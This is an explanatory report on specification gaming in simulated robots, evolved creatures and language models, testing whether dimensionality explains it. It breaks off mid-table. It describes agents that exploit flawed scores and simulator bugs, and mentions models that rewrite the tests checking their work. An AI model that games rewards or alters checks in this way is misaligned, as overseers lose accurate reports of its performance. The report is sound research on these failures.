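# Specification gaming in simple simulations, and whether high dimensionality explains it

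## What is specification gaming, and what does "dimensionality" count?

Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Researchers have reported it in simulated robots, evolutionary experiments, video-game players and language models. One family of explanations attributes it to high dimensionality. On this view, AI systems, or the human values they ought to serve, have too many dimensions for a single score to track. Simple simulations are good for testing this because their dimensions are mostly easy to count and an experimenter can usually see the gaming by watching.

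### A walker that earns reward for speed

HalfCheetah is a simulated robot that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. It has a torso, a head and two legs, and it moves only forwards, backwards, up and down. Its goal is to run forward as fast as possible, according to the *Half Cheetah* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a standard library of test environments.

The body and the ground exist in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. The simulator uses the current position and velocity of each body part, and the torques at the joints, to calculate where everything will be a hundredth of a second later. It then repeats the calculation from the new state. The result approximates real physics, more closely in some situations than in others.

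A policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. Every twentieth of a second, HalfCheetah's policy receives 17 numbers (eight positions and angles, nine velocities) and returns six, one torque for each powered joint. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used simple linear policies, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the readings. For HalfCheetah, such a policy has 6 × 17 = 102 weights, which determine how the robot moves.

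After each action the environment returns a reward:

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques)

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the rewards add up to a total score.

An optimizer is a procedure that adjusts the weights to raise that total. The basic version in Mania and colleagues' paper starts with every weight at zero. It picks a random direction in the space of weights, runs the robot once with the weights nudged that way and once with them nudged the opposite way, and compares the two scores. It does this for a batch of directions, shifts the weights towards the better-scoring side of each in proportion to the difference, and repeats. Evolutionary algorithms also search for high scores, but they do so by copying the high-scoring candidates with random changes and discarding the rest. The score they use is called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity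 of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

In this report, "proxy" means the number that the search actually raises, whether that is a reward or the value of a fitness function. The intended objective is what the designers wanted, whether or not they could write it down.

The only information the optimizer in this loop receives about the designers' goal of running is a score for each set of weights, so if a robot that slides on its face covers ground faster than one that gallops, the weights move towards sliding. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, describes a similar real case, in which a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. An exploit is a particular behaviour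 or design that gains proxy score through a flaw.

### Flawed scores and flawed environments

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort cases of gaming into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score is flawed, so the agent can earn points for the wrong thing while staying within the rules. In the second, the score is reasonable, but a glitch or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge.

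The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which learned policies control small armies in the video game StarCraft II, produced examples of both a flawed score and a flawed environment. The score rewarded damage to enemy units, including damage to their shields, and one faction's shields grow back. Against that faction, the policies repeatedly shot down the shields and let them recover instead of killing the units, because each round of damage earned more reward. The flaw in the environment appeared in another early experiment, where rewards climbed and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The units had left the area in which the learned policies controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly competent, had taken over.

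The usual repairs differ too: a designer rewrites a bad score but patches a bad environment. But Dharna and colleagues call the distinction fuzzy, and the runaway armies illustrate why. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could not step in. If they had instead deducted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have classified the same behaviour under flawed scores. If the label depends on the repair, "the simulator was at fault" and "the score was at fault" can describe the same flaw, so it makes sense to treat them as a single candidate cause.

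Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, since not all of them are gaming. Near the gaming end, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down. At the other end, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move shocked experts and proved pivotal. In both cases a search found a high-scoring solution that people had not foreseen, but the cases differ in how well the score matched what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

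Cases of specification gaming are hard to count because someone has to say what the intention was, and the experimenter often works that out only after seeing the exploit. A walker that slides is a failure for an engineer who needs a gait for a real machine, but it might delight someone who only wanted to know the fastest way across a flat floor. Surprise does not settle whether a behavior is gaming, since Lehman and colleagues treat surprise as a fact about the experimenter's expectations.

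### Four things to count

"High-dimensional" has at least four meanings in this subject, leaving aside the everyday one in which HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional robot.

**Search dimension** is the number of adjustable quantities in the policy, genome or design. The experimenter chooses it, and it can vary widely without making the task any harder. In cart-pole, a classic exercise, a cart slides along a track and must keep a hinged pole upright. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the policy gets four readings and picks one of two pushes, left or right. *Local policy search with Bayesian optimization* (2021) uses a policy with four weights, which pushes one way if the weighted sum of the readings is positive and the other way if not. *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) uses a tiny neural network with 13 adjustable numbers and a continuous push. The documentation for Stable-Baselines3,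 a library of learning algorithms, gives a default network of two layers of 64 units for several common methods (*Policy Networks*). For cart-pole, that comes to 4,610 adjustable numbers in the part that picks the push.

**State and action dimension** is the number of variables that describe the environment and the agent's controls. This count varies less, though it still depends on which variables are included. The Humanoid benchmark, in which a simulated person should walk forward, has 348 readings according to Gymnasium's *Humanoid*. Only 45 of them are positions and velocities. The other 303 are quantities the simulator computes anyway, such as inertias and contact forces, and a user can exclude them from the readings without changing the body.

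**Objective dimension** is the number of separate attributes of the outcome that the designers care about. Arguments about the complexity of human values usually concern this number. Documentation pages don't list these attributes, only the terms of the written reward. Cart-pole gives one point for every step until the episode ends. *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* replaces that with five penalties, on the pole's angle, the cart's position, the speed of each and the size of the push, although the task is still to balance a pole. HalfCheetah's reward has two terms, and MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Halfcheetah*, which reports each objective separately, also has two. The counts differ for Humanoid. Gymnasium has four terms (a bonus for staying up, forward speed, and penalties for effort and for hard contact), while MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid* has two.

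Written terms can also reward things that nobody wants for their own sake. Humanoid earns 5 points for each step on which it has not fallen, so a Humanoid that stands still for a whole episode collects nearly 5,000 points. Mania and colleagues suspected that such bonuses were there to help a certain class of policies train. A designer may well also want things the formula leaves out, such as a gait that a real machine could copy or one that would not wear out its knees. These are omitted attributes, meaning attributes that matter to the intended objective but are missing from the proxy. The number of written terms is therefore a poor estimate of objective dimension, and it can be too high or too low.

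The fourth count is the **size of the input to a learned evaluator**. When no formula gives the score, people can judge examples of behaviour, and a model trained on their judgements supplies the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a model can be wrong because the human feedback was wrong or because the model generalizes badly to new behaviour. The three benchmarks here use formulas and have no learned evaluator. One for HalfCheetah would take 23 numbers if given the robot's readings and torques, or 12,288 if given a single 64-by-64-pixel colour picture.

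The table gives the counts for the current versions of the three benchmarks. The numbers of readings, controls and reward terms come from Gymnasium. The numbers of weights are calculated using Stable-Baselines3's 64-unit default for the network.

| System | Readings | Controls | Weights, linear policy | Weights, default network | Terms in written reward | Inputs to learned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
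| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 (two options) | 4 | 4,610 | 1 | no evaluator |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 102 | about 5,700 | 2 | no evaluator |
| Humanoid | 348 | 17 | 5,916 | about 27,600 | 4 | no evaluator |

A large language model exceeds the range of this table. Its search dimension is its number of weights, which is in the billions. Its state is the text so far, and a learned evaluator that grades its answers has to take whole passages as input. There is no agreed figure for its objective dimension.

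The ranking of the small systems depends on which column is used. Cart-pole with the default network has about 45 times as many search dimensions as HalfCheetah with a linear policy, but less than a quarter as many readings. Humanoid has 20 times as many readings as HalfCheetah, but the same number of objectives by MO-Gymnasium's count. The claim that gaming happens in high-dimensional systems is therefore vague until its proponent picks a column. An exploit in a robot with 102 weights would count against a claim about search dimension but not one about objective dimension, because the designers of a simple robot may still have many unstated wishes about how it should move.

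### Two rival causes

Optimization strength is how far a search can raise the proxy, whether through more candidates, longer training or a more capable optimizer. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Strength can change while every count in the table stays the same. Mania and colleagues ran several versions of their random search on Humanoid, all with linear policies of the same size. The plainer versions never reached a score of 6,000, but a version that first rescaled the readings to a common range did so after about 142,600 episodes. Any exploit that scored above 6,000 would have been within reach of only that version, even though the body and reward were the same for all of them.

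The other rival explanation is exploitability, meaning how many flaws the simulator and score contain, how much reward they yield and how easily search finds them. In Gymnasium, a Humanoid episode ends as soon as the torso drops below a height of 1 metre, which rules out crawling and sliding along the floor. A HalfCheetah episode never ends early, so a cheetah that has landed on its back still earns reward for any forward speed. Adding or removing a height limit changes which exploits earn reward without adding a dimension of any kind. The simulator's physics matters as well. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, looked back on the success of random search and wrote that these benchmarks seem "more about taking advantage of simulation approximations in MuJoCo" than about learning reasonable ways to walk. This interpretation of his own results attributes the success largely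 to the simulator, but it does not measure how many flaws the simulator has.

The dimensionality explanation holds that high dimensionality in the system, the objective or the evaluator causes gaming, roughly because each extra dimension is one more thing a score can miss. The stronger version, the threshold claim, is that in low-dimensional systems a scalar reward (a single number) is adequate and gaming does not arise. One clear case of gaming in a system that is low on the relevant count would refute it. The weaker version, the gradient claim, is only that gaming becomes more likely or more harmful as dimensionality rises. A single case can't refute this, so testing it requires comparisons in which the dimensions change while optimization strength and exploitability stay the same. Such comparisons are hard to find because people who build larger systems tend to train them harder and write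 more complicated simulators for them. The question is how much of the gaming in simple simulated systems comes from dimensionality, on any of the four counts, and how much comes from strong search and flaws that the search can find.

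## Why might many dimensions make a reward easier to game?

### More places for a score to go wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes six sources of reward hacking, two of which involve complexity or dimension. It compares complexity in agents to complexity in software, where more complex programs tend to have more bugs. The objective function is one part of a larger system, so an agent with more parts and more possible strategies is more likely to have a workable hack available. In Super Mario, for example, an agent can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game.

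Sophisticated goals involve abstract concepts, so designers may need a neural network to judge whether the agent has met them, and specially crafted inputs can fool neural networks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that a reward learned over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking "if it has pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

The more inputs a learned evaluator has, the more likely it is that at least one leads to a serious error. Suppose each input has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of leading to a region where the evaluator gives absurdly high scores. With d inputs, the chance of at least one such region is 1 − 0.99^d. This is 21% for an evaluator that takes HalfCheetah's 23 readings and torques, and almost 100% for one that takes the 12,288 numbers in a small colour picture. The 1% is made up, and independence is a poor assumption for pictures,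 where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. A bad region also does no harm until a search reaches it, which depends on how strong the search is and how heavy the tails of the evaluator's errors are. But the calculation illustrates the argument that risk rises with each input from the first onwards, rather than appearing only above some threshold.

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They thought the problems might not occur in the "relatively simple systems" of 2016, or that designers might be able to correct them without much harm. But they also noted that learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games.

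The other four sources don't need a large system. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can close its eyes, even if it has few joints. If designers reward the robot for using bleach because good cleaning normally uses it up, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues cite the bleach example as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

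### Variables that the objective leaves out

Two years earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a different argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short contribution to an online discussion. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

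Omitted variables can reach extremes because the reward doesn't penalize them. Suppose HalfCheetah ran slightly faster the harder its head hit the ground. Its reward counts speed and effort but not impacts, so nothing in the reward would offset the gain from hitting harder, and the search would favor harder impacts until the body or the simulator imposed a limit. The search would not push an omitted variable toward an extreme if it had no influence on speed or effort, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often".

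Russell's n is the number of variables the system can set, while the harm depends on the variables that people care about but the objective omits. His description already fits a system with n = 2 and k = 1, where the objective depends on only one of the two variables. In his description, a large n matters only if it widens the gap between n and k.

### What happens to omitted attributes under a budget

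Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this idea. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility, U, increases with every attribute. So does a constraint function, C, which represents the use of limited resources, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot list everything that matters, so the robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those. The robot then moves the world through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

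Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the process could not have settled on the old one.

That alone doesn't show any harm, since a world with less of some minor attribute and more of everything else might be better. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which harm is guaranteed. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least that level must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition is equivalent to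 the following guarantee. For any level of utility, however low, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. The condition tends to hold when returns diminish, so that each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resource as it grows.

Their example has four attributes. A system that recommends content affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are hard to measure. As the optimizer runs, utility rises at first, then levels off and drops. Using any of the six possible pairs of attributes as the proxy eventually leads to a loss of utility.

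### A worked example

A simpler case separates the number of attributes from the number that the proxy omits. Utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the attributes, so each attribute has diminishing returns. The budget is 5 units per attribute, and no attribute can fall below 0.1. The best division gives each attribute 5 units. The proxy is the same sum, taken only over the J attributes that the designers listed.

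By Theorem 1, each omitted attribute falls from 5 to 0.1. That costs ln(5/0.1) = ln 50, or about 3.91 units of utility. It also frees 4.9 units of budget, which the optimizer divides equally among the listed attributes. With K = L − J omitted attributes, the total loss is

loss = K × ln 50 − J × ln(1 + 0.98 × K/J)

where the second term is the gain from the freed budget.

| Attributes (L) | In the proxy (J) | Omitted (K) | Total loss | Loss per attribute |
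|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.23 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 2.94 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 161.4 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 382.7 | 3.83 |

If the proxy omits one attribute, going from 2 attributes to 100 slightly reduces the total loss. The budget freed by the omission does more good when it is spread over 99 attributes than when it all goes to one that is already well supplied. The loss per attribute is more than fifty times as large with 2 attributes as with 100. Losses are large only in the rows where the proxy omits many attributes.

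People who care about 100 things will probably forget more of them than people who care about two, and a defender of the dimensionality explanation can point to this in reply. If designers always miss half, the total loss grows in proportion to L, although the loss per attribute stays the same. But this defense adds a premise about how much designers forget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that nobody can list all the relevant attributes, and their theorems require only that J is less than L.

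The loss also depends on the floor, which limits how bad things can get along an omitted dimension. In the two-attribute case, raising the floor from 0.1 to 1 cuts the loss from 3.23 to 1.02, and lowering it to 0.001 increases the loss to 7.82. The floor is a property of the environment that the number of dimensions doesn't capture.

The model also assumes that the robot always reaches the maximum of the proxy, so it can't separate the damage caused by dimension from the damage caused by optimization strength. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing an incomplete proxy raises true utility near the starting point if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most and the robot wastes no resources. They also consider a robot that holds every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, this robot's gains on the proxy also raise true utility, even though L and J are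 the same as before. The damage in the model comes from trading omitted attributes away, so it occurs only if the environment allows that trade.

Simulated robots may not fit this model well. In the model, a single budget links all the attributes, but a walker's speed and the wear on its knees may not compete. The model also leaves out simulator bugs. A glitch that lets a creature gain energy from nothing would relax the resource constraint, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat as fixed.

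### Is compactness the right condition?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in a philosophy journal, Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness doesn't explain when optimizing a proxy does harm, because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The weakness is that Theorem 2 guarantees a loss of utility only if the floor on each feature is low enough, and it may not be. Neth imagines a world with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can go below zero. Feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world began with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimizing the incomplete proxy was better than doing nothing. The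 compactness condition holds in both cases.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose true utility is an S-shaped function of x + y that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner, but the compactness condition fails. Neth argues that optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

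Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor, so a proxy optimizer never ends up at the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves the world worse than it was. In the worked example with two attributes, even a start of just 1 unit of each satisfies Actual Balance, because utility is 0 at the start and −0.01 where the optimizer ends.

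These conditions are better for judging whether a given proxy is dangerous. They require an omitted feature to matter enough, and neither refers to the number of features. Neth argues that AI systems deserve special concern because of heavy optimization and large-scale deployment. Neth also acknowledges that these results, like the original theorems, describe the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives.

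The model also covers only proxies that include some of the right attributes and omit others. Designers might instead include every attribute but give them the wrong weights, or care about a single quantity and measure something else that usually goes along with it. The bleach example is of the last kind: a designer who cares only about a clean office can still get bleach poured down the drain, so a one-dimensional objective does not protect against a bad measurement.

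### More tools, more unchecked qualities

Two papers from 2026 apply the idea of omitted dimensions to large AI models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, start from economic theory about employees who shift their effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure. They assume that the quality of the output has N dimensions, with N at least 2, and that the evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N. They also assume that the agent's effort responds to the evaluation and that its total effort is limited. Finally, they assume that each tool, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact.

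The agent in this model cares partly about the score and partly about what the designers want. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. If the designers give dimension i a weight of wᵢ and the evaluation gives it rᵢ, the agent acts as if the weight were

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it does not cover.

The distortion index of a dimension is this effective weight divided by the designers' weight, wᵢ. An index above 1 on an evaluated dimension predicts too much effort there, and one below 1 predicts too little, at least when every dimension turns effort into quality in the same way. Unevaluated dimensions all have an index of 1 − λ, the lowest in the system. Wang and Huang note that designers can often calculate rᵢ from the reward model, so they can use the index to predict where an agent will put in too little effort before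 deployment.

Suppose there are two dimensions and the evaluation covers one. Let λ be one half, all the weights be 1, and quality be the square root of effort. The indices are then 1 and 0.5, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, though the designers would prefer an even split. The designers lose about 5% of the achievable value. This is much milder than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where value falls to its minimum, because half of the agent's motivation still comes from what the designers want.

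The claim that severity grows "without bound" depends on how the dimensions of quality increase with the number of tools. With T tools and an interaction between every pair, there are at least T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. Wang and Huang argue that evaluation budgets grow much more slowly, because someone has to design tests for each interaction. If evaluators test one dimension per tool, they cover 18% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 2% with 100, and this share approaches zero as the number of tools grows.

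The assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that severity grows. Wang and Huang infer the growth in severity from their first proposition, which proves that some distortion exists whenever K is less than N, not that distortion increases as coverage falls. In the square-root example, the loss can shrink as coverage falls. With 100 dimensions, the designers lose 5.1% of the achievable value if the evaluation covers 50 of them, but 0.5% if it covers only one, because the agent's weights on the other 99 are still in the right proportion to each other. The trend reverses again if the evaluation's total weight stays at 100 and is divided among the dimensions it covers. The losses are then 11% with 50 dimensions covered and 80% with one. So severity in this model depends not only on coverage but also on how strongly the score rewards the dimensions it includes, which is closer to optimization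 strength than to dimension.

Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest testing the same model with larger and larger sets of tools and measuring qualities that its evaluation ignores.

### Compressed objectives and single numbers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), offers a looser account called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. The true objective depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both earn full marks from a checker that examines only the final answer. Training then pushes the model towards whichever of the equally scored behaviours is easiest to produce.

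On this hypothesis, compression interacts with two other forces. Optimization pushes the model into regions where the score is a poor guide, and mutual adaptation leads the model and its evaluator into shared blind spots as they change in response to each other. Wang and colleagues follow Skalse and colleagues in treating reward hacking as optimization that raises the proxy while true performance falls. They suggest that in high-dimensional, open-ended settings, reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs. This implies that large models differ from older, simpler systems, but also that the simpler systems had those bugs.

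The hypothesis is hard to use as evidence for dimensionality, because it doesn't give dimensionality a role of its own. If a model games its evaluator more as it becomes more capable, that fits the hypothesis whether the cause is the richness of human values or the strength of the training. The survey also includes models that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. Compression explains little about this, because the flaw is that the model can access the tests.

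Both 2026 papers also tend to conflate the number of attributes a score depends on with the number of values it returns. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator with a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But compressing many attributes into one number does no harm if the number ranks outcomes correctly. The designers' own objective in Wang and Huang's model is a weighted sum, which is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would do exactly what the designers wanted. In the worked example, a proxy that summed the logarithms of all 100 attributes would return one number and cause no loss.

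There are separate reasons to doubt that one number can always do this. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded to DeepMind researchers' argument that maximizing a scalar reward could produce general intelligence. They argue that real decisions involve conflicting objectives, and that the usual method of adding these up with fixed weights misses some of the best compromises. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on speed and safety. Whatever the weights, one of the lopsided policies gets a weighted average of at least 5, so the balanced policy never ranks first, even if people want it. A nonlinear formula could rank it first. But some preferences, such as a strict priority in which any gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed, cannot be represented by a single number when both vary continuously. Vamplew and colleagues add that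 an agent given only a scalar cannot see the separate objectives, so it cannot adapt quickly when people's priorities change.

Two objectives are enough to cause these difficulties. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a tightly constrained task like the board game Go may have a single, clear objective. However, they write that specifying a reward is difficult "even in trivial systems", and they expect much more potential for mistakes in complex ones. They credit the point about trivial systems to Amodei and colleagues, who made it more cautiously.

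### Who is committed to what?

None of these authors defends the threshold claim, that low-dimensional systems are free of gaming. Amodei and colleagues come closest when they say that the problems "may not occur" in simple systems. They also say that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously, but that is a threshold for danger, not for gaming. Wang and Huang exempt only tasks with a single dimension of quality, and they think every non-trivial task has more. Two variables are enough for gaming according to Russell, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and Neth. The threshold claim is therefore stronger than the positions its most likely supporters have taken, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

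The claim that more dimensions mean more or worse gaming has more support, but its supporters aren't all talking about the same increase.

| Source | What increases | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Complexity of the agent and its environment; inputs to a learned reward | Larger agents find no more hacks than smaller ones after equal training in equally buggy environments |
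| Wang and Huang | Number of tools, and with it the number of unchecked qualities | The same model neglects unchecked qualities no more when it has more tools |
| Wang and colleagues | Compression of the objective, together with optimization and mutual adaptation | Scores that discard more of the objective lead to no more hacking under equally strong optimization |
| Vamplew and colleagues | Complexity of the system and generality of the agent | Designers of complex systems misspecify rewards no more often than designers of simple ones |

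The arguments from Russell and from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not belong in this table. They concern variables the reward omits, and would still hold if gaming were equally common at every size. It would count against them if a strong optimizer left an important omitted variable alone even though trading it away would have raised the score.

The gradient claim also becomes untestable if its supporters count dimensions after seeing the results. Wang and Huang acknowledge that N depends on how the analyst divides up "quality". If a simulated walker slides on its face, someone can always say that the designers omitted the attribute "not sliding on its face", and can explain every other exploit the same way. Objective dimension can explain exploits only if someone lists the attributes before the search begins. The search, state and action dimensions are easier to test in this respect, since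 the experimenter fixes them when building the system.

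## How did evolved virtual creatures exploit their physics simulators?

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims released a video of simulated creatures built from blocks. An evolutionary search had produced both their bodies and their movements. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) says he selected them for swimming, walking, jumping, following, and competing for control of a green cube, and mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating.

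Lehman and colleagues describe those methods in more detail. They asked digital evolution researchers for stories of surprising results and published 32 of the 90 they received. Sims is a co-author, as are Peter Krčah and Nick Cheney, who had similar problems with later creatures. Their accounts are therefore first-hand, although Sims's appeared more than twenty years after his experiments. Because the editors wanted surprising stories, the collection is good evidence of how particular exploits worked but not of how common exploits are.

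### Block bodies and growing genomes

Each of Sims's creatures is a set of rectangular blocks linked by joints. Sensors detect the angle of each joint, whether a block's face is touching something and, for some tasks, the direction of a light. These signals pass through a small network of "neurons". Each neuron applies one of 23 simple functions, such as a sum, a threshold or a repeating wave, to at most three weighted inputs. The network's outputs act as muscle forces at the joints.

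The genome is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Each node describes one block's size, the joint that attaches it to its parent block, and the neurons inside it. Each arrow gives the position, angle and scale at which to attach the next block. The program builds a creature by following the arrows from a starting node. A short genome can describe a large body because arrows can reuse nodes. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of similar blocks, like a tail, and two arrows to the same node can produce a pair of limbs, each with its own copy of the neurons.

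A typical run had 300 creatures per generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations, so it tested at most about 30,000 creatures. Sims tested each creature for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best-scoring fifth, and replaced the rest with their offspring. Some offspring were copies of one parent and others combined two parents, usually with random mutations.

Mutations can add or remove nodes and arrows, so Sims's genomes vary in size and his search has no fixed number of dimensions. By some counts, his creatures are not low-dimensional either. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe a later reconstruction of the system that ran on ordinary PCs. They generally capped bodies at between 4 and 10 parts and typically allowed 5 to 8 controller components in each part. With three weighted inputs per component, the upper end of those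 ranges allows 240 weights, not counting the numbers that describe the body, compared with 102 weights in HalfCheetah's linear policy.

The written score, by contrast, usually had one term, such as speed. These creatures are arguably too complicated to refute the threshold claim, at least as a claim about search dimension. But the flaws they exploited can be examined separately from the creatures, and some of those flaws need only one or two variables.

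### Falling instead of walking

Sims scored land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

Height helped because a taller body travels farther when it falls. If a uniform pole H metres tall topples about its foot without slipping, its centre of mass starts H/2 metres above the foot and ends H/2 metres to one side of it. Its average ground speed over ten seconds is therefore H/20 metres per second. A 4-metre pole scores 0.2 metres per second just by falling, and an 8-metre pole scores twice that. Two variables, the pole's angle and how fast it is changing, are enough to describe the fall.

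The fault was in the score, which gave full credit for movement that came from the creature's starting height. The simulated gravity worked correctly. Before the test, Sims switched off friction and muscle forces and let the body sink until its centre of mass reached a stable low point, so a tower would collapse before scoring began. Some of the walkers that evolved after this change shuffled or hobbled, while others moved like inchworms, crawled on leg-like limbs or hopped.

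Sims took similar precautions in the contest for the cube. He let each creature settle, then placed it behind a slanted plane, which forced taller creatures to start further away. Some creatures still got to the cube by reaching out as they fell forwards onto it.

*Genetic Robots* (2006) describes a programmer's personal project that had the same problem with much simpler bodies. The robots were made of weights and springs in a two-dimensional room, and some of the springs contracted rhythmically as muscles. The first score measured how well a robot got from one side of the room to the other, and the search produced a tall stick that fell over. The programmer changed the score to reward touching one wall and then the other as quickly as possible. The new score was also faulty, and the search produced a very wide robot that collapsed, touching the right wall and then the left.

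The programmer then removed the walls and measured the distance covered in a fixed time. A pogo stick evolved, and pogo sticks kept evolving even when the strength of gravity changed from one generation to the next. This time a bug in the simulator was partly responsible. The code left out mass when it calculated the force of gravity, so heavy weights fell more slowly than light ones, and the pogo stick had a very heavy top. After the programmer fixed the bug, a leaning triangle evolved, and no change of settings produced a working pogo stick again.

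The triangle could not reverse direction, so the programmer restored the walls and made the muscles switch phase whenever a robot touched one. The search again produced a robot that relied on falling, starting as far to the right as it could and ending up flat on the left. The programmer finally got a walker by leaving the early part of each test out of the score, up to half of the distance travelled in later generations. The programmer concluded that the simple cheats were a problem mainly because they outscored more interesting machines that were slow at first. This account is one person's recollection. Seven years later, the search did not reproduce the first two robots, so the programmer rebuilt them by hand for the pictures.

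### Energy from twitching

Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the physics simulator. The simulator first used Euler's method, the simplest way of calculating motion from forces, which treats the current velocity and acceleration as constant over each short time step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up when something moved quickly. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, gained energy from the errors and travelled through the water at unrealistic speeds.

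A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point and v its velocity. Let ω be the speed of the oscillation in radians per second, where one full cycle is 2π radians. The spring gives the weight an acceleration of −ω²x. Its energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), which in reality never changes. One Euler step of length h gives

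new x = x + hv
new v = v − hω²x

To find the new energy, square both and add them:

(new v)² + ω²(new x)²
= v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x² + ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²
= (1 + ω²h²)(v² + ω²x²)

The two terms containing xv cancel, so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², wherever the weight is and whichever way it is moving. This factor is always greater than 1, so the errors never average out. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle. An Euler step moves in a straight line along the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle.

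The table gives the factor by which the energy grows.

| ω (radians per second) | Cycles per second | After 1 s, h = 0.01 s | After 10 s, h = 0.01 s | After 10 s, h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.09 | 2.46 | 1.09 |
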